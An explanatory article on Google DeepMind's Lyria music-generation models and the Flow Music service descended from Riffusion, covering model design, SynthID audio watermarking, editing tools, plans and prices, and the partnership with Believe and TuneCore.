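# Google's Lyria 3.5 music model and the Flow Music Spaces studio

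## Before 2026: AI music generators and the first Lyria models

Lyria is Google DeepMind's family of AI models for generating music, and Flow Music is Google's web and mobile service for making songs with AI. On 24 July 2026, Google expanded Spaces, the part of Flow Music where users build instruments and music apps by describing them in words. On 29 July, it added Lyria 3.5, which Google (2026) called its newest music generation model, to Flow Music. Lyria came out of DeepMind's research and its work with YouTube, while Flow Music began outside Google in 2022 as a hobby project called Riffusion.

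### What a music generator takes in and gives out

A music generation model turns a description into a recording. Google Cloud's developer guide *Lyria* includes a sample request for Lyria 2, a 2025 model. The prompt describes a hopeful orchestral piece with soaring strings and brass, and a negative prompt lists what to leave out, in this case dissonance and minor keys. The request also includes a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices so that repeating the request produces the same music. After 10 to 20 seconds, the model returns a 32.8-second instrumental audio file. A prompt can also be a simple list. One from Google DeepMind lists three genres, a funk bass, an electric guitar, a female voice and a tempo of 95 beats per minute. Some generators also accept lyrics or a hummed tune.

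The file holds finished sound, with no score or separate tracks, so a user who likes everything except the drums cannot easily change the drums alone. Stem-splitting software tries to recover a recording's individual layers, called stems, from the mix. A stem might contain the vocals, the drums or the bass. Musicians usually record, arrange and mix these layers in software called a digital audio workstation (DAW). They can add instruments or effects to the DAW by loading plug-ins, which commonly use the VST3 or AU format. Outside developers call a model from their own software through an interface called an API.

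A small Google experiment from 2025 combines most of these. *The Infinite Crate (Lyria RealTime VST)*, from Google's music and AI research project Magenta, which began in 2016, presents a plug-in for the DAWs Ableton and Logic. The musician types a few prompts, the plug-in sends them through the API to a Lyria model, and newly generated music flows into the DAW for the musician to sample or play along with. Switches are meant to mute the bass, the drums or everything else, but Google Magenta said only that the plug-in "attempts" this, and it described the tempo and key settings as imprecise.

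Vibe coding means making a program by describing it in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code. In July 2026, Google called Spaces a "vibe coding tool for building any custom instrument or music app", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Google's Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces*.

One second of stereo audio at a sampling rate of 48 kHz is 96,000 numbers, so most music generators work on a compressed version of the sound. They differ in how they generate it. A codec language model represents sound as a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed list, and predicts each token from those before it, much as a chatbot does with text. A latent diffusion model starts with random noise in the compressed representation, removes the noise step by step under the guidance of the prompt, and decodes the result into sound. *Live Music Models* (Google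 DeepMind's Lyria Team, 2025) sorts many earlier generators into these two groups. It notes that many diffusion systems are fast enough to keep up with playback, but they generate the start and end of a clip together, so they are poorly suited to music that must start playing before the rest has been decided.

### Lyria from 2023 to 2025

Google DeepMind announced the first Lyria on 16 November 2023, in partnership with YouTube. Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) described the difficulty of keeping music continuous across phrases, verses and longer passages when several voices and instruments sound at once, a problem that has persisted in later Lyria models. The first product, Dream Track, avoided most of that difficulty because its tracks were short. It was an experiment for Shorts, YouTube's short-video format. A creator typed in an idea and picked one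 of nine artists who had agreed to take part, including Charli XCX, John Legend, Sia and T-Pain. Lyria then generated lyrics, a backing track and an AI version of that artist's voice. YouTube's *An early look at the possibilities as we experiment with AI* said that tracks could last up to 30 seconds and that the experiment was open to a small group of selected creators in the United States.

Alongside Dream Track, DeepMind showed a set of tools for professionals that took sound as input. In demonstrations, the tools turned beatboxing into a drum loop, singing into an orchestral score and keyboard chords into a choir. Only members of YouTube's Music AI Incubator, a group of artists, songwriters and producers, were to test them. In the same announcement, DeepMind introduced SynthID for audio, an inaudible watermark that identifies recordings made by Google's AI. SynthID converts the sound wave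 into a picture of its frequencies over time and adds the watermark there. DeepMind designed the watermark to survive MP3 compression, added noise and changes in speed, but published no detection rates with the announcement.

MusicFX DJ, which Google previewed in May 2024 and released in a reworked form in October, generated an endless stream of music that users could adjust as it played. Google DeepMind's *New generative AI tools open the doors of music creation* (2024) described sliders that set the weight of each text prompt, and controls for changing the key, tempo and brightness and for adding or removing the bass or drums. The stream was 48 kHz stereo, and users could download 60 seconds of it. MusicFX DJ was open to the public. Google had not opened its professional tools, by then called Music AI Sandbox, to the public, but it promised "trusted testers" a new version with a multi-track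 view for arranging a song. Dream Track had also changed, and American creators could use it to generate instrumental soundtracks in a range of genres.

On 9 April 2025, Google offered the original Lyria to approved customers of Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, as Warren Barkley of Google Cloud announced in *Vertex AI is now the only platform with generative media models* (2025). Fifteen days later, Google introduced Lyria 2, for finished clips, and Lyria RealTime, for continuous streams. According to Google DeepMind's *Music AI Sandbox, now with new features and broader access* (2025), musicians could use them in the Sandbox to create a part from a description, with their own lyrics placed along a timeline, extend an existing clip, or edit one by changing its style or bridging a gap. Musicians in the United States could sign up for access. The producer Sidecar Tommy, one of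 the musicians Google quoted, uploaded a melody for the tool to transform and then continued working on the results in his own DAW. DeepLearning.AI's *Music Generation for Pros* contrasted this approach with Suno and Udio, two rival services that it thought appealed more to casual musicians.

Google opened Lyria 2 to YouTube Shorts creators and to businesses on Vertex AI at its May 2025 developer conference. The model could arrange vocals for a soloist or a full choir, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O* (2025), but the version that developers call through the API makes only instrumentals. Google Cloud's *Lyria 2* lists that version's release date as 27 October 2025 and its limit as four clips per prompt, each up to 32.8 seconds long. YouTube also used Lyria 2 in Speech to Song, a tool that turned dialogue into music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out,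 Suno*.

Lyria RealTime had no fixed length, and anyone with access to the Gemini API could build on it. Google Magenta's *Lyria RealTime API* identified MusicFX DJ as the model's first public experiment. It is a codec language model, and the Lyria Team explained its workings largely through Magenta RealTime, a smaller sibling with the same general design that anyone may download. The model generates music in chunks of two seconds. Before each chunk it takes in the previous five chunks, ten seconds of music, together with a description of the style that the player wants now. That description is an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar sounds and similar words lie close together. With several prompts p₁, p₂ and so on, and slider weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the style is their weighted average:

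c = (w₁M(p₁) + w₂M(p₂) + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

M is the model that turns a prompt into an embedding. Averaging the embeddings of "techno" and "flute" gives a result close to the embedding of "techno flute", so a player can shift gradually from one style to the other by moving one slider slowly.

Speed is the hard part because the model must generate two seconds of music in less than two seconds. Magenta RealTime represents audio as 25 frames per second with 16 tokens each, or 400 tokens per second. It uses the previous ten seconds as context but keeps only the four coarsest tokens per frame, which cuts the context from 4,000 tokens to 1,000. The larger version ran at 1.8 times playback speed on a high-end Nvidia H100 chip.

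The drawback is that neither live model can refer back to anything older than ten seconds. The Lyria Team judged this enough for melodies, rhythms and chord progressions but too little for the structure of a whole song. Google has also given conflicting figures for the delay. Google Magenta promised developers that they would hear the effect of moving a control within two seconds, while the Lyria Team wrote in its list of limitations that a new prompt may take "two or more seconds". The Lyria Team's figure is more believable, because a change made in the middle of a chunk has to wait for the next one.

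The same paper compares Magenta RealTime with two other downloadable models, Stable Audio Open and MusicGen, on 47-second instrumentals. On a standard measure of prompt adherence, meaning how closely the music follows what the user asked for, Magenta RealTime scored 0.35, against 0.41 for Stable Audio Open and 0.31 for MusicGen. On a measure of how far the generated audio lies from real recordings, where lower is better, Magenta RealTime scored 72, Stable Audio Open 97 and MusicGen 190. The Lyria Team suggested that Stable Audio Open may have led on prompt adherence because it was trained with the same embeddings that the measure uses. These results suggest that a generator can sound good and still follow instructions less well than a rival, so a company's claims of progress on the two should be judged separately.

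### Riffusion: music from an image model

Flow Music descends from Riffusion, an open-source hobby project that Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros released in December 2022. It went viral, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google acquires AI music platform*. Forsgren and Martiros (2022) wrote in *Riffusion* that they started with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that makes images from text. They kept its design and trained it further on images of sound paired with descriptions.

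A spectrogram is an image of sound. Time runs from left to right and frequency from bottom to top, and the colour of each point shows how strong that frequency is at that moment. A sharp vertical line is a short sound like the tap of a hi-hat, and a curve is a gliding pitch. When a user typed "funk bassline with a jazzy saxophone solo", the latent diffusion model turned random noise into a spectrogram that matched the words, the same way it would generate any other picture. Ordinary audio software then converted the spectrogram into about five seconds of sound.

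A sound is a sum of waves, and rebuilding it exactly requires both the strength of each wave and its phase, or position in its cycle. Riffusion's pictures contain only the strengths, because Forsgren and Martiros considered phases chaotic and hard to learn. Riffusion uses the long-established Griffin-Lim algorithm to estimate phases consistent with the picture, then produces the audio from the strengths and these estimates.

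The model makes five-second clips, and clips made independently do not join smoothly because they differ in key, tempo and downbeat. Forsgren and Martiros therefore made all the clips in a sequence variations on one starting spectrogram, cut to a whole number of bars. They then moved in small steps from one prompt to another through the model's latent space, the compressed representation in which it works. Every point on the way decodes into a plausible clip, so the music changes gradually. One 20-step passage from the sound of typing to jazz lasts 1 minute 42 seconds. The starting spectrogram also limited which prompts worked well. A prompt for a genre much faster than the spectrogram's tempo produced what Forsgren and Martiros called "poor, generic audio". As with Lyria RealTime, the procedure has no step for planning a verse or a chorus.

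The hobby became a company in 2023. That October it raised $4 million and, as Music Business Worldwide reported, launched an app that turned a musical style and some lyrics into short, shareable "riffs". Alex Pall and Drew Taggart of the pop duo The Chainsmokers joined as advisers. A later model, Fuzz, removed the five-second limit. According to VentureBeat, it could generate complete songs from text, audio clips or images, and it adapted to each user's taste over time. Fuzz could therefore produce longer pieces than Google's Lyria 2, which stopped at about half a minute per clip.

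In July 2025 the company launched ProducerAI as Riffusion's successor. Most music generators gave users a form to fill in, but ProducerAI let them chat with an AI agent that made songs, worked on lyrics with them and remixed the results. According to AI Musicpreneur, a site with guides for musicians, the service was invitation-only at that stage, though its reviewer could also get in with an old Riffusion account. The site reported that a song took one to two minutes to make. The agent used the startup's own models, the most advanced of which was FUZZ-2.0, until February 2026, when Google took over ProducerAI and, according to The Verge's *This Chainsmokers-approved AI music producer is joining Google*, moved it to a preview of Lyria 3.

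## February and March 2026: Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro

Google released Lyria 3 on 18 February 2026, days before it took over ProducerAI. The model was available in Google's chatbot app, Gemini, as a beta for adults in eight languages. Users described a song or uploaded a photo or video, and Gemini returned a 30-second track with cover art. In *A new way to express yourself*, Google product managers Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026) listed three improvements over earlier Lyria models: Lyria 3 wrote its own lyrics, gave users more control over style, vocals and tempo, and made more realistic and complex music. They wrote that the goal "isn't to create a musical masterpiece", which Gizmodo's *Google Launches Music Generation Model to Make Songs 30-Seconds at a Time* interpreted as a nice way of saying that some of the songs would be bad. *Gemini's Music Generator*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter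 The Batch, put the potential audience at more than 750 million Gemini users, compared with about two million paid subscribers for Suno.

Dream Track had imitated the voices of singers who agreed to take part, but Google ruled out imitation with Lyria 3. If a prompt names an artist, Gemini is meant to produce only a similar style or mood, and filters compare the result with existing content. Yawili and Hamed Torres conceded that this approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report tracks that violated their rights.

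### How latent diffusion makes a song

Google's fullest technical account of its song generator is a model card, a short document about a model's design, training and limits. Google DeepMind published the card, *Lyria 3* (2026), on launch day and updated it in March. It covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions", which on a plain reading includes Lyria 3.5. It describes the architecture in a single sentence, which states that Lyria 3 uses "latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". Latents are the numbers that make up a compressed recording, and "temporal" suggests that they are ordered in time, unlike the picture latents of Riffusion.

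Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has published a model of the same general type in enough detail to show how each step works. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (Evans, Zukowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which generates up to 4 minutes 45 seconds of stereo music from a text prompt.

The first step is to compress the audio. Three minutes of stereo sound, at 44,100 samples per second in each channel, contains 15,876,000 samples. Stability AI's encoder, a neural network, reduces each second to 21.5 steps of 64 numbers each. Three minutes then takes about 3,870 steps, or roughly 248,000 numbers, about 1/64 as many as in the original.

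The length of the sequence matters even more than the amount of data, because the transformer that removes the noise compares every position with every other position. With 3,870 positions, it has about 15 million pairs to compare. If each of the 7,938,000 sampling moments in the raw recording were a position, it would have about 63 trillion.

Training adjusts the encoder together with a decoder, which rebuilds the waveform from the compressed version, so that the rebuilt sound comes closer to the original. The decoder can't fully restore what the encoder discards, so compression limits the sound quality of the whole system. Evans and colleagues used half as many steps per second as Stability AI's previous model, and the decoder's score on a standard measure of waveform accuracy fell from 8.6 to 7.1 decibels. They accepted the loss so that a whole song would fit into the model at once.

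The transformer learns to remove noise by practising on recordings to which the researchers have added it. Let x be a compressed recording and ε a list of random numbers of the same length. The noisy version is

z = ax + bε, where a² + b² = 1.

When b is close to 0 the music is almost intact, and when b is close to 1 it has almost disappeared. The transformer receives z, the noise level and a description of the recording. It learns to predict the quantity

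v = aε − bx.

If the prediction is right, simple arithmetic recovers the clean recording, because x = az − bv.

To make a new song, the model starts with pure noise and a prompt. Its first estimate of x is vague because many songs would fit the prompt and the noise contains none of them. The model therefore moves only a little way towards that estimate, and the transformer makes another from the slightly cleaner result. Evans and colleagues repeated this for 100 steps.

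The prompt steers every step. Another network, trained on pairs of recordings and descriptions, turns the words into embeddings, much as Lyria RealTime does. The transformer then makes two predictions, v₁ with the prompt and v₀ without it, and the model exaggerates the difference between them:

v = v₀ + s(v₁ − v₀).

With s = 1, the model would use the prediction made with the prompt unchanged. Evans and colleagues set s to 7, which pushes the music much harder towards the description. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latents into sound. Generating the full 4 minutes 45 seconds took 13 seconds on one graphics processor. For a shorter piece, the user specifies a length and the model fills the remaining time with silence, which software can trim.

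Because the model removes noise from the whole piece at once, it can shape the opening and a later return of the same theme together. Lyria RealTime instead generates two seconds at a time, using only ten seconds of context. In a listening test with 26 music producers and researchers, the structure of Stability AI's longest pieces scored 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for pieces of the same length from MusicGen, a codec language model, and 4.3 for real two-minute recordings. Evans and colleagues chose the test samples themselves, including some "outstanding generations" from their own model, so the scores reflect its best output and are a poor guide to its typical output.

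Google DeepMind has not published the equivalent figures for Lyria 3, such as its compression ratio, number of steps or size. It also has not explained how the model sings. Stability AI's model had no input for lyrics and, when asked for vocals, produced voice-like melodies without intelligible words. Lyria 3 sings real words, and the card lists lyrics as an output alongside audio. According to Google's developer guide, the model returns lyrics and song structure with each short clip. One plausible explanation is that a language model writes the words and a plan before the diffusion model generates the sound, but Google has not confirmed this.

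Images probably reach the model through a similar text step. Google advertises image prompts, but the model card lists text as the only input. The Batch reported that the Gemini app converts images and videos to text and passes the text to Lyria 3, which would explain the discrepancy.

### Training, evaluation and early listeners

Google DeepMind trained Lyria 3 on recordings with text captions "at different levels of detail". Google does not explain why in the card, but Stability AI's training method suggests a reason. Evans and colleagues built each training description from a random selection of facts about the recording, such as its instruments, mood and tempo, so their model learned to follow a specific request without needing every detail. Varied captions should likewise help Lyria 3 follow both a five-word prompt and a full paragraph.

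Before training, Google DeepMind removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality. A model is more likely to memorise a recording that appears repeatedly in its training data. Evans and colleagues found 5,566 repeated recordings in a catalogue of 806,284 files. They then compared their model's output with the training set, listened to the closest matches and found no copying. The Lyria 3 model card reports no such test and does not identify the source of the recordings, which became the subject of a legal dispute in March.

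The card also lists supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model generates music, a judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring results more likely. The judges here were people and a "critic", which in machine learning usually means another model that gives scores. Google DeepMind does not say what they rewarded. It lists both methods under risks and mitigations, next to dataset filtering and watermarking, so it may have used them to block unwanted output, to improve the music, or both.

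To evaluate Lyria 3, Google DeepMind worked with music experts on a set of prompts covering genres, moods and instruments. Some concepts resembled the training data and others lay outside it. Google DeepMind used human raters and automated measures to assess musical quality and aesthetics, vocals, audio fidelity and prompt adherence. The comparison included several music generators, but the model card names only Lyria 2.

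Google DeepMind reported that Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on Lyria 2 in audio fidelity and, for music with lyrics, followed both simple and complex instructions more accurately. It published no scores and did not give the number of prompts or listeners. It also tested musical quality and vocals but reported no results for either. The model card covers later versions too, but the only comparison it describes is between Lyria 3 and Lyria 2, so these results do not extend to Lyria 3.5.

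Two journalists who tried a handful of 30-second clips in Gemini generally preferred the music to the lyrics, which both criticized. In Engadget's *Gemini can now generate a 30-second approximation*, the reviewer thought the instrumental parts often sounded great but found the lyrics "alternately corny and strange". In Tom's Guide's *I made 3 songs with Gemini's Lyria 3*, Elton Jones asked for a grumbling hip-hop song about a snowstorm in New York and found the beat decent but the rapping so bad that it was funny. He liked a rock song about meeting the wrestler Jake "The Snake" Roberts, made from a photo and a prompt, more than he had expected. He thought it sounded like a real wrestler's entrance music, corny lyrics included. He also asked for house music at 120 to 130 beats per minute and found the result solid but generic. In July, Google claimed better lyrics among the improvements in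 Lyria 3.5.

### SynthID: marking and checking a track

Google puts its SynthID watermark into every Lyria 3 track. The software adds the mark to the track's spectrogram, then converts the spectrogram back into sound. According to Google DeepMind, that conversion uses properties of the audio to keep the mark inaudible. A detector can look for the mark throughout a track, which can help show whether Lyria made only part of a song.

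When Google launched Lyria 3, it also let Gemini users check audio for the mark. A user signs in, uploads a file and asks whether Google AI made it. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a Google help page, gives the limits as 100 MB and one hour per file, with about ten audio checks per 24 hours. A positive result means that Google's AI created or edited at least part of the file. Google says on the page that a negative result means its AI was not involved, but also warns that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one, and another company's AI could still have made the music.

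Gemini gives its answer in conversation, combining the check with what Yawili and Hamed Torres called "its own reasoning". This can introduce errors even when the detector works. In July 2026, *Warning*, by Schenk of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reported that when he uploaded a second file to a chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first (Schenk, 2026). He tried real and AI-made images and videos in both orders, and the second answer was wrong each time. He did not test audio. Google told him on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and his tests appeared to confirm it.

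Google also has a separate checking site, SynthID Detector, which it introduced to a limited group of testers in 2025. The site highlights the parts of a file most likely to carry the mark (Google, *SynthID Detector*). Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). By then, a SynthID mark no longer showed that a file came from Google, because OpenAI had begun adding SynthID to supported audio on 31 July (OpenAI, 2026, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*). The public site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). According to Google's help page, Gemini recognises only Google's marks.

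There is little public evidence of how well the watermark survives editing. Google's 2023 announcement and its later descriptions of the audio watermark give no detection rates for edited music. ElevenLabs, an AI audio company that uses SynthID, reported a high detection rate, few false alarms and resistance to cropping in its own benchmarks. This is useful evidence from outside Google, but ElevenLabs is a partner with a product to promote, and the summary of results gives no percentages.

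Independent research gives reason for caution about audio watermarks in general. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-source systems, not including SynthID, and found that none withstood every kind of distortion. *MusicMark* (2026) attributes much of this fragility to adding the mark after a model has finished the music. By Google's description, SynthID also starts from a finished waveform. However, *MusicMark* proposes a rival method that adds the mark during generation, so its comparison is not impartial, and it does not establish how SynthID would perform. Durability matters because musicians might, in their ordinary work, split a Lyria song into stems, replace the drums and mix the result again.

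### From 30-second clips to three-minute songs

On 25 March 2026, five weeks after the launch, Google introduced Lyria 3 Pro, which raised the limit on song length from 30 seconds to three minutes and could follow requests for particular parts of a song, such as an intro, verse, chorus or bridge. Google did not explain how it had lengthened the songs. At Stability AI, Evans and colleagues lengthened theirs by training a model in two stages. They used 70,000 GPU hours (hours of computing on a single graphics processor) to train it on music of up to 3 minutes 10 seconds, then another 15,000 on pieces of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds. Automated measures showed no loss of quality.

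Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* offered developers two models, Lyria 3 Pro for full songs and Lyria 3 Clip for fast 30-second pieces, such as background loops and social media posts. On Vertex AI, Google called the short version simply Lyria 3. Both models produce 44.1 kHz stereo sound. Artlist, which offers the models to its customers, says on its *Lyria 3* help page that the 30-second tracks usually lack a proper structure and start and end abruptly, whereas Pro songs, which last from one to three minutes, have a real beginning and ending.

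Developers could set the tempo and specify when lyrics should start and stop. In Google AI Studio, the company's website for trying its models, "Composer mode" let them build a song section by section, with a separate description, timing and intensity for each. One of Google's sample apps was an alarm clock that woke its user with a new song about the day's weather and appointments. *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models* (Gupta and Miyara, 2026) explained to businesses that users could supply their own lyrics, or write "instrumental" in the prompt to leave out the singing.

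In the Gemini app, free users were still limited to 30-second songs. Paying subscribers got 30 seconds if they selected the "Fast" version of Gemini and up to three minutes if they selected "Thinking" or "Pro". Google also added the models to Vids, its video-making app, and made Lyria 3 Pro available in ProducerAI to free and paying users worldwide.

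## February to May 2026: ProducerAI becomes Google Flow Music

Google announced its takeover of ProducerAI on 24 February 2026, six days after launching Lyria 3, and added Lyria 3 Pro to the service a month later. Roman (2026) wrote in *ProducerAI* that the service was "joining Google Labs", which develops Google's experimental products. WSGR, the law firm that represented Google, called the deal an acquisition. Neither gave a price. Music Business Worldwide, citing a LinkedIn post by a ProducerAI executive, reported that the whole team appeared to be moving to Google Labs and Google DeepMind.

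ProducerAI was small compared with its main rival, Suno, which investors had valued at $2.45 billion the previous November and which reported annual revenue of $200 million. Elias Roman, a senior director at Google Labs who had sold his music startup Songza to Google in 2014, thought ProducerAI's advantage was conversation. He told The Verge that with other services a user enters a prompt and "roll[s] the slot machine", whereas good music comes from a long exchange of ideas.

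Google kept the name ProducerAI for about two months. 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to 'Google Flow Music'* reported that the company renamed the service in April to match Flow, its video tool. Flow had started in May 2025 as a tool for film-makers and later added image generation and editing. At Google's developer conference, I/O, on 19 May 2026, Roman said the company wanted these tools in one family because creators had to move between many separate and often expensive applications, which interrupted their work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Flow adds agentic brainstorming, more precise editing tools and sharing features* (2026). The merger was only partial. Google launched separate mobile apps for Flow and Flow Music that day, and Flow Music kept its own credit system.

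### From a conversation to a recording

A user starts a session by describing a song to Producer, the chat assistant. The description can be as short as "Lofi beat with a melancholic cello", a sample prompt that the music distributor TuneCore gives its artists. The user can also attach a recording or an image as a reference, according to *Lyria 3.5 Flow Music Workflow for Video Soundtracks* (2026), a guide by Sonilo, which sells its own music tool.

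Producer runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. It interprets the conversation and writes the request for the music, and Lyria generates the audio. Google has not published the form of that request, but an unofficial interface that lets programmers control Flow Music from their own software gives some idea of it. In its documentation, *Edit a song* (2026), each song has a "sound prompt" describing the music and separate lyrics divided into verses and choruses. One error message from Flow Music contains the words "producer/tool-call", which suggests that Producer uses the music generator as a tool, much as other AI agents use a search engine or a calculator. The documentation dates from 3 June 2026, and Google may have changed the system since.

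Each request returns up to two versions of the song, according to *FlowMusic API v1* (2026), part of the same documentation. The user can pick one and continue the conversation from there. Google's image model, Nano Banana, makes the cover art, and its video model, Veo, makes music videos. At I/O, Google added a newer video model, Gemini Omni Flash, for paying subscribers. Subscribers can tell Producer which people, scenes and visual style they want, and the model can fit these to the song's story and pace. Producer can also build instruments and effects in Spaces.

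The conversation saves the user from rewriting the whole prompt after each attempt, but it doesn't show how Producer will make a change, which matters to a musician. On its iPhone app page, Google suggests asking Producer to "make the bass punchier". Producer could turn up the low frequencies in the existing recording, which would keep every note, or it could generate new music with Lyria, which might change the performance.

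### What each editing tool changes

Google introduced the first set of remix tools in April, alongside the new name. They extend a song, replace parts of it or produce variations. Google's examples included turning a lo-fi piano intro into "a massive dubstep drop" and replacing several choruses at once. At I/O, Google added tools for changing any highlighted passage, rewriting or translating lyrics, and making covers.

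Users can extend a song by adding new music at the end or from a point they choose. In the unofficial interface, they describe the addition and set its length, from one second to five minutes, with a default of two and a half minutes. Extending is probably how users get past Lyria 3 Pro's three-minute limit. The May version can also take a section of a user's song and continue it in a different direction.

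To replace a section, the user marks where it starts and ends and describes the replacement. Lyria generates new music for that stretch and leaves the rest unchanged. Google has not explained how this works, but latent diffusion suits the task. A model can hold the compressed music on either side fixed and generate only the gap from noise, fitting the new passage to what comes before and after.

However, the boundaries limit an edit to a span of time, not to one instrument. *Edit a song* gives the example of asking for softer piano in the first eight seconds. The request has no setting to protect the drums in those eight seconds, so they may change too.

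Variations give the user several takes of the same part. Google's example was to "try 5 variations of a guitar solo to find the perfect take". The unofficial interface has no separate command for variations, but it lets the user set the random seed. Replacing the solo five times, with a different seed each time, would produce five takes and leave the surrounding music in place. Producer may do something similar.

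Lyric changes are harder to confine to one passage. Google promised at I/O that users could rewrite or translate the words in a highlighted passage "without altering the rest of your track". The equivalent command in the unofficial interface takes a full set of lyrics and regenerates the song, normally with the original sound prompt. Reusing the prompt should preserve the style, but it does not guarantee the same melody or voice. Translation is difficult because the new words may have a different number of syllables, so the rhythm would have to change to fit them.

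A cover, by contrast, keeps the melody and structure and changes the style of the whole song. The unofficial interface has a strength setting from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. Sources disagree about which songs users may cover. SiliconANGLE reported that Roman described taking a famous song and changing its style and lyrics, whereas Google's announcement limits the tool to "full songs you make in Google Flow Music". Google's version is more likely to be right. The unofficial documentation also lists uploaded recordings among those that Flow Music cannot edit, which would rule out uploading a hit and asking for a cover.

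Flow Music can split a song into stems without changing the original. According to *Edit a song*, this takes 15 to 60 seconds and produces four new recordings: drums, bass, vocals and everything else. Neither the reports of the April release nor Google's May announcement mentions stems, but the feature existed by 3 June. When Sonilo checked Google's help pages on 8 September, they still did not specify which stems a user would get.

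The interface also offers six audio effects that do not require Lyria to generate new music: trimming, fading, volume, reverb, left-right position and a simple equalizer. These are not enough for one of TuneCore's more technical prompts, which includes a quarter-note delay (a timed echo) on the lead synthesizer. None of the six is a delay, and none can pick out one instrument from the mix, so Producer would need another way to add the echo.

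For example, a musician might enter the prompt about the lo-fi beat and the cello and ask for a two-minute song with a singer. Producer would write the sound prompt and lyrics, Lyria would return two versions, and the musician might keep the second.

1. The piano at the start is too loud. The musician highlights the first eight seconds and asks for a softer one. Lyria generates those eight seconds again, and the remaining 1 minute 52 seconds stay as they were.
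2. The second verse is clumsy, so the musician highlights it and supplies new lines for the model to sing.
3. The song ends abruptly. The musician asks for a 30-second instrumental outro, which brings the length to two and a half minutes.
4. The musician splits the song into stems and loads them into a DAW to replace the drums.

The last step works well for the drums, which have their own stem. The cello and piano would both be in the fourth stem, so the musician would need different separation software or another attempt in Flow Music to turn down one without the other.

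### Plans, prices and rights

Flow Music has a free plan and three paid ones. Subscribers to Google's general AI plans get a Flow Music plan at no extra cost, but the names do not match. Google AI Plus includes Flow Music's Starter plan, and Google AI Pro includes Flow Music's Plus plan. The Starter allowance comes from Google's help page for AI Plus as of 23 October 2026, and the other allowances come from the help pages for Google AI Pro on 30 May and Google AI Ultra on 23 June. The prices are from Google's listing for the iPhone app on 5 June. The number of songs a user can generate at once comes from RGB.ir's *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion*, which is based on a 12 August check of the pricing page.

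| Flow Music plan | Included with | Credits per month | Google's estimate of songs | Songs at once | Monthly price | Yearly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | – | Daily credits only | – | 2 | $0 | $0 |
| Starter | Google AI Plus | 3,000 | 600 | 8 | $7.99 | $70.99 |
| Plus | Google AI Pro | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12 | $24.99 | $214.99 |
| Member | Google AI Ultra | 30,000 | 6,000 | 16 | $64.00 | $569.99 |

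On the web, the paid plans cost $6, $18 and $48 a month when billed yearly, almost the same as the yearly prices in the app. An extra 1,000 credits cost $5.99 in the app, more than twice the price of the same number in a monthly Starter plan.

Google's estimates work out to five credits per song. The unofficial documentation lists about the same number for one request, so the 600 songs in the Starter plan are 600 attempts. Someone who needs ten attempts to get a song they like would finish about 60 a month, or fewer if they also spend credits on edits.

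Free users get 500 credits a day, enough for about 100 requests, according to Geeky Gadgets. If they used all of them every day, they could make far more music in a month than the Starter plan's 3,000 credits alone would allow. But every plan includes daily credits, according to *FlowMusic API v1*, so a paid plan's monthly credits would add to the daily ones. The extra credits would mainly help people who make a lot of music in a short time.

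RGB.ir found in August that every plan, including the free one, allows downloads as MP3, WAV or M4A files and as separate stems. Users can also download several songs in a single zip file. This makes the free plan quite generous for musicians, who would need WAV files and stems to continue the work in a DAW.

It is less clear whether free users may sell their music. Google lists "commercial use rights" among the benefits of all three subscriptions, but its subscription help pages do not cover the free plan. RGB.ir found nothing about commercial rights on the public pricing page. Forsgren (2026) wrote in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* that Google does not claim ownership of original content made with Flow Music. That statement covers only Google's own claim and does not mean that a user can stop others from copying the song.

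According to Sonilo, Google's privacy notice allows the company to use uploads and conversations to improve its services, though users can change this with a setting. A musician would want to check that setting before uploading an unreleased song.

The iPhone app launched at I/O. Google promised an Android version and said every feature was available on the web. Apple's store rates the app for ages 13 and up, but Google says on its help pages that Flow Music users must be at least 18 and live in a supported region. RGB.ir could not find out which regions are supported because the link to the list led back to the same page.

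### The agreement with Believe and TuneCore

On 6 May, between the renaming and I/O, Google announced a partnership with Believe, an international artist development company, and its distribution service TuneCore. Seth Forsgren, a Riffusion co-founder who was now Flow Music's group product manager, wrote that he and his bandmates had built the service with a small community of artists and were ready to offer it more widely. The partnership would help Google reach many working musicians.

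They would also choose a group of artists and producers to meet Google's product team every week. Forsgren said these "ambassadors" could influence the future of Flow Music. He did not say how many they would choose or whether Google would pay them.

Forsgren described Flow Music as a place for Believe's artists to explore ideas, whether they were starting an album or finishing a lyric. TuneCore told its members that they could use Flow Music to make a high-quality demo or try an unfamiliar genre before their next release. It also offered them bonus credits but did not say how many. New users would receive the credits automatically when they signed up through TuneCore, while existing Flow Music users had to write to Google's support team.

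Both companies presented the agreement as a way to give artists a tool. Neither Forsgren's announcement nor TuneCore's guide mentions a licence for Google to train its models on the artists' recordings.

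## 24 July 2026 and after: Spaces grows into a studio

Spaces was already part of ProducerAI when Google took over the service in February 2026. In Spaces, the AI turns a user's description into a small browser app. The user tries the app, describes any changes and can then make it public. Other people can open a public Space and remix it, which means altering the program, not a song.

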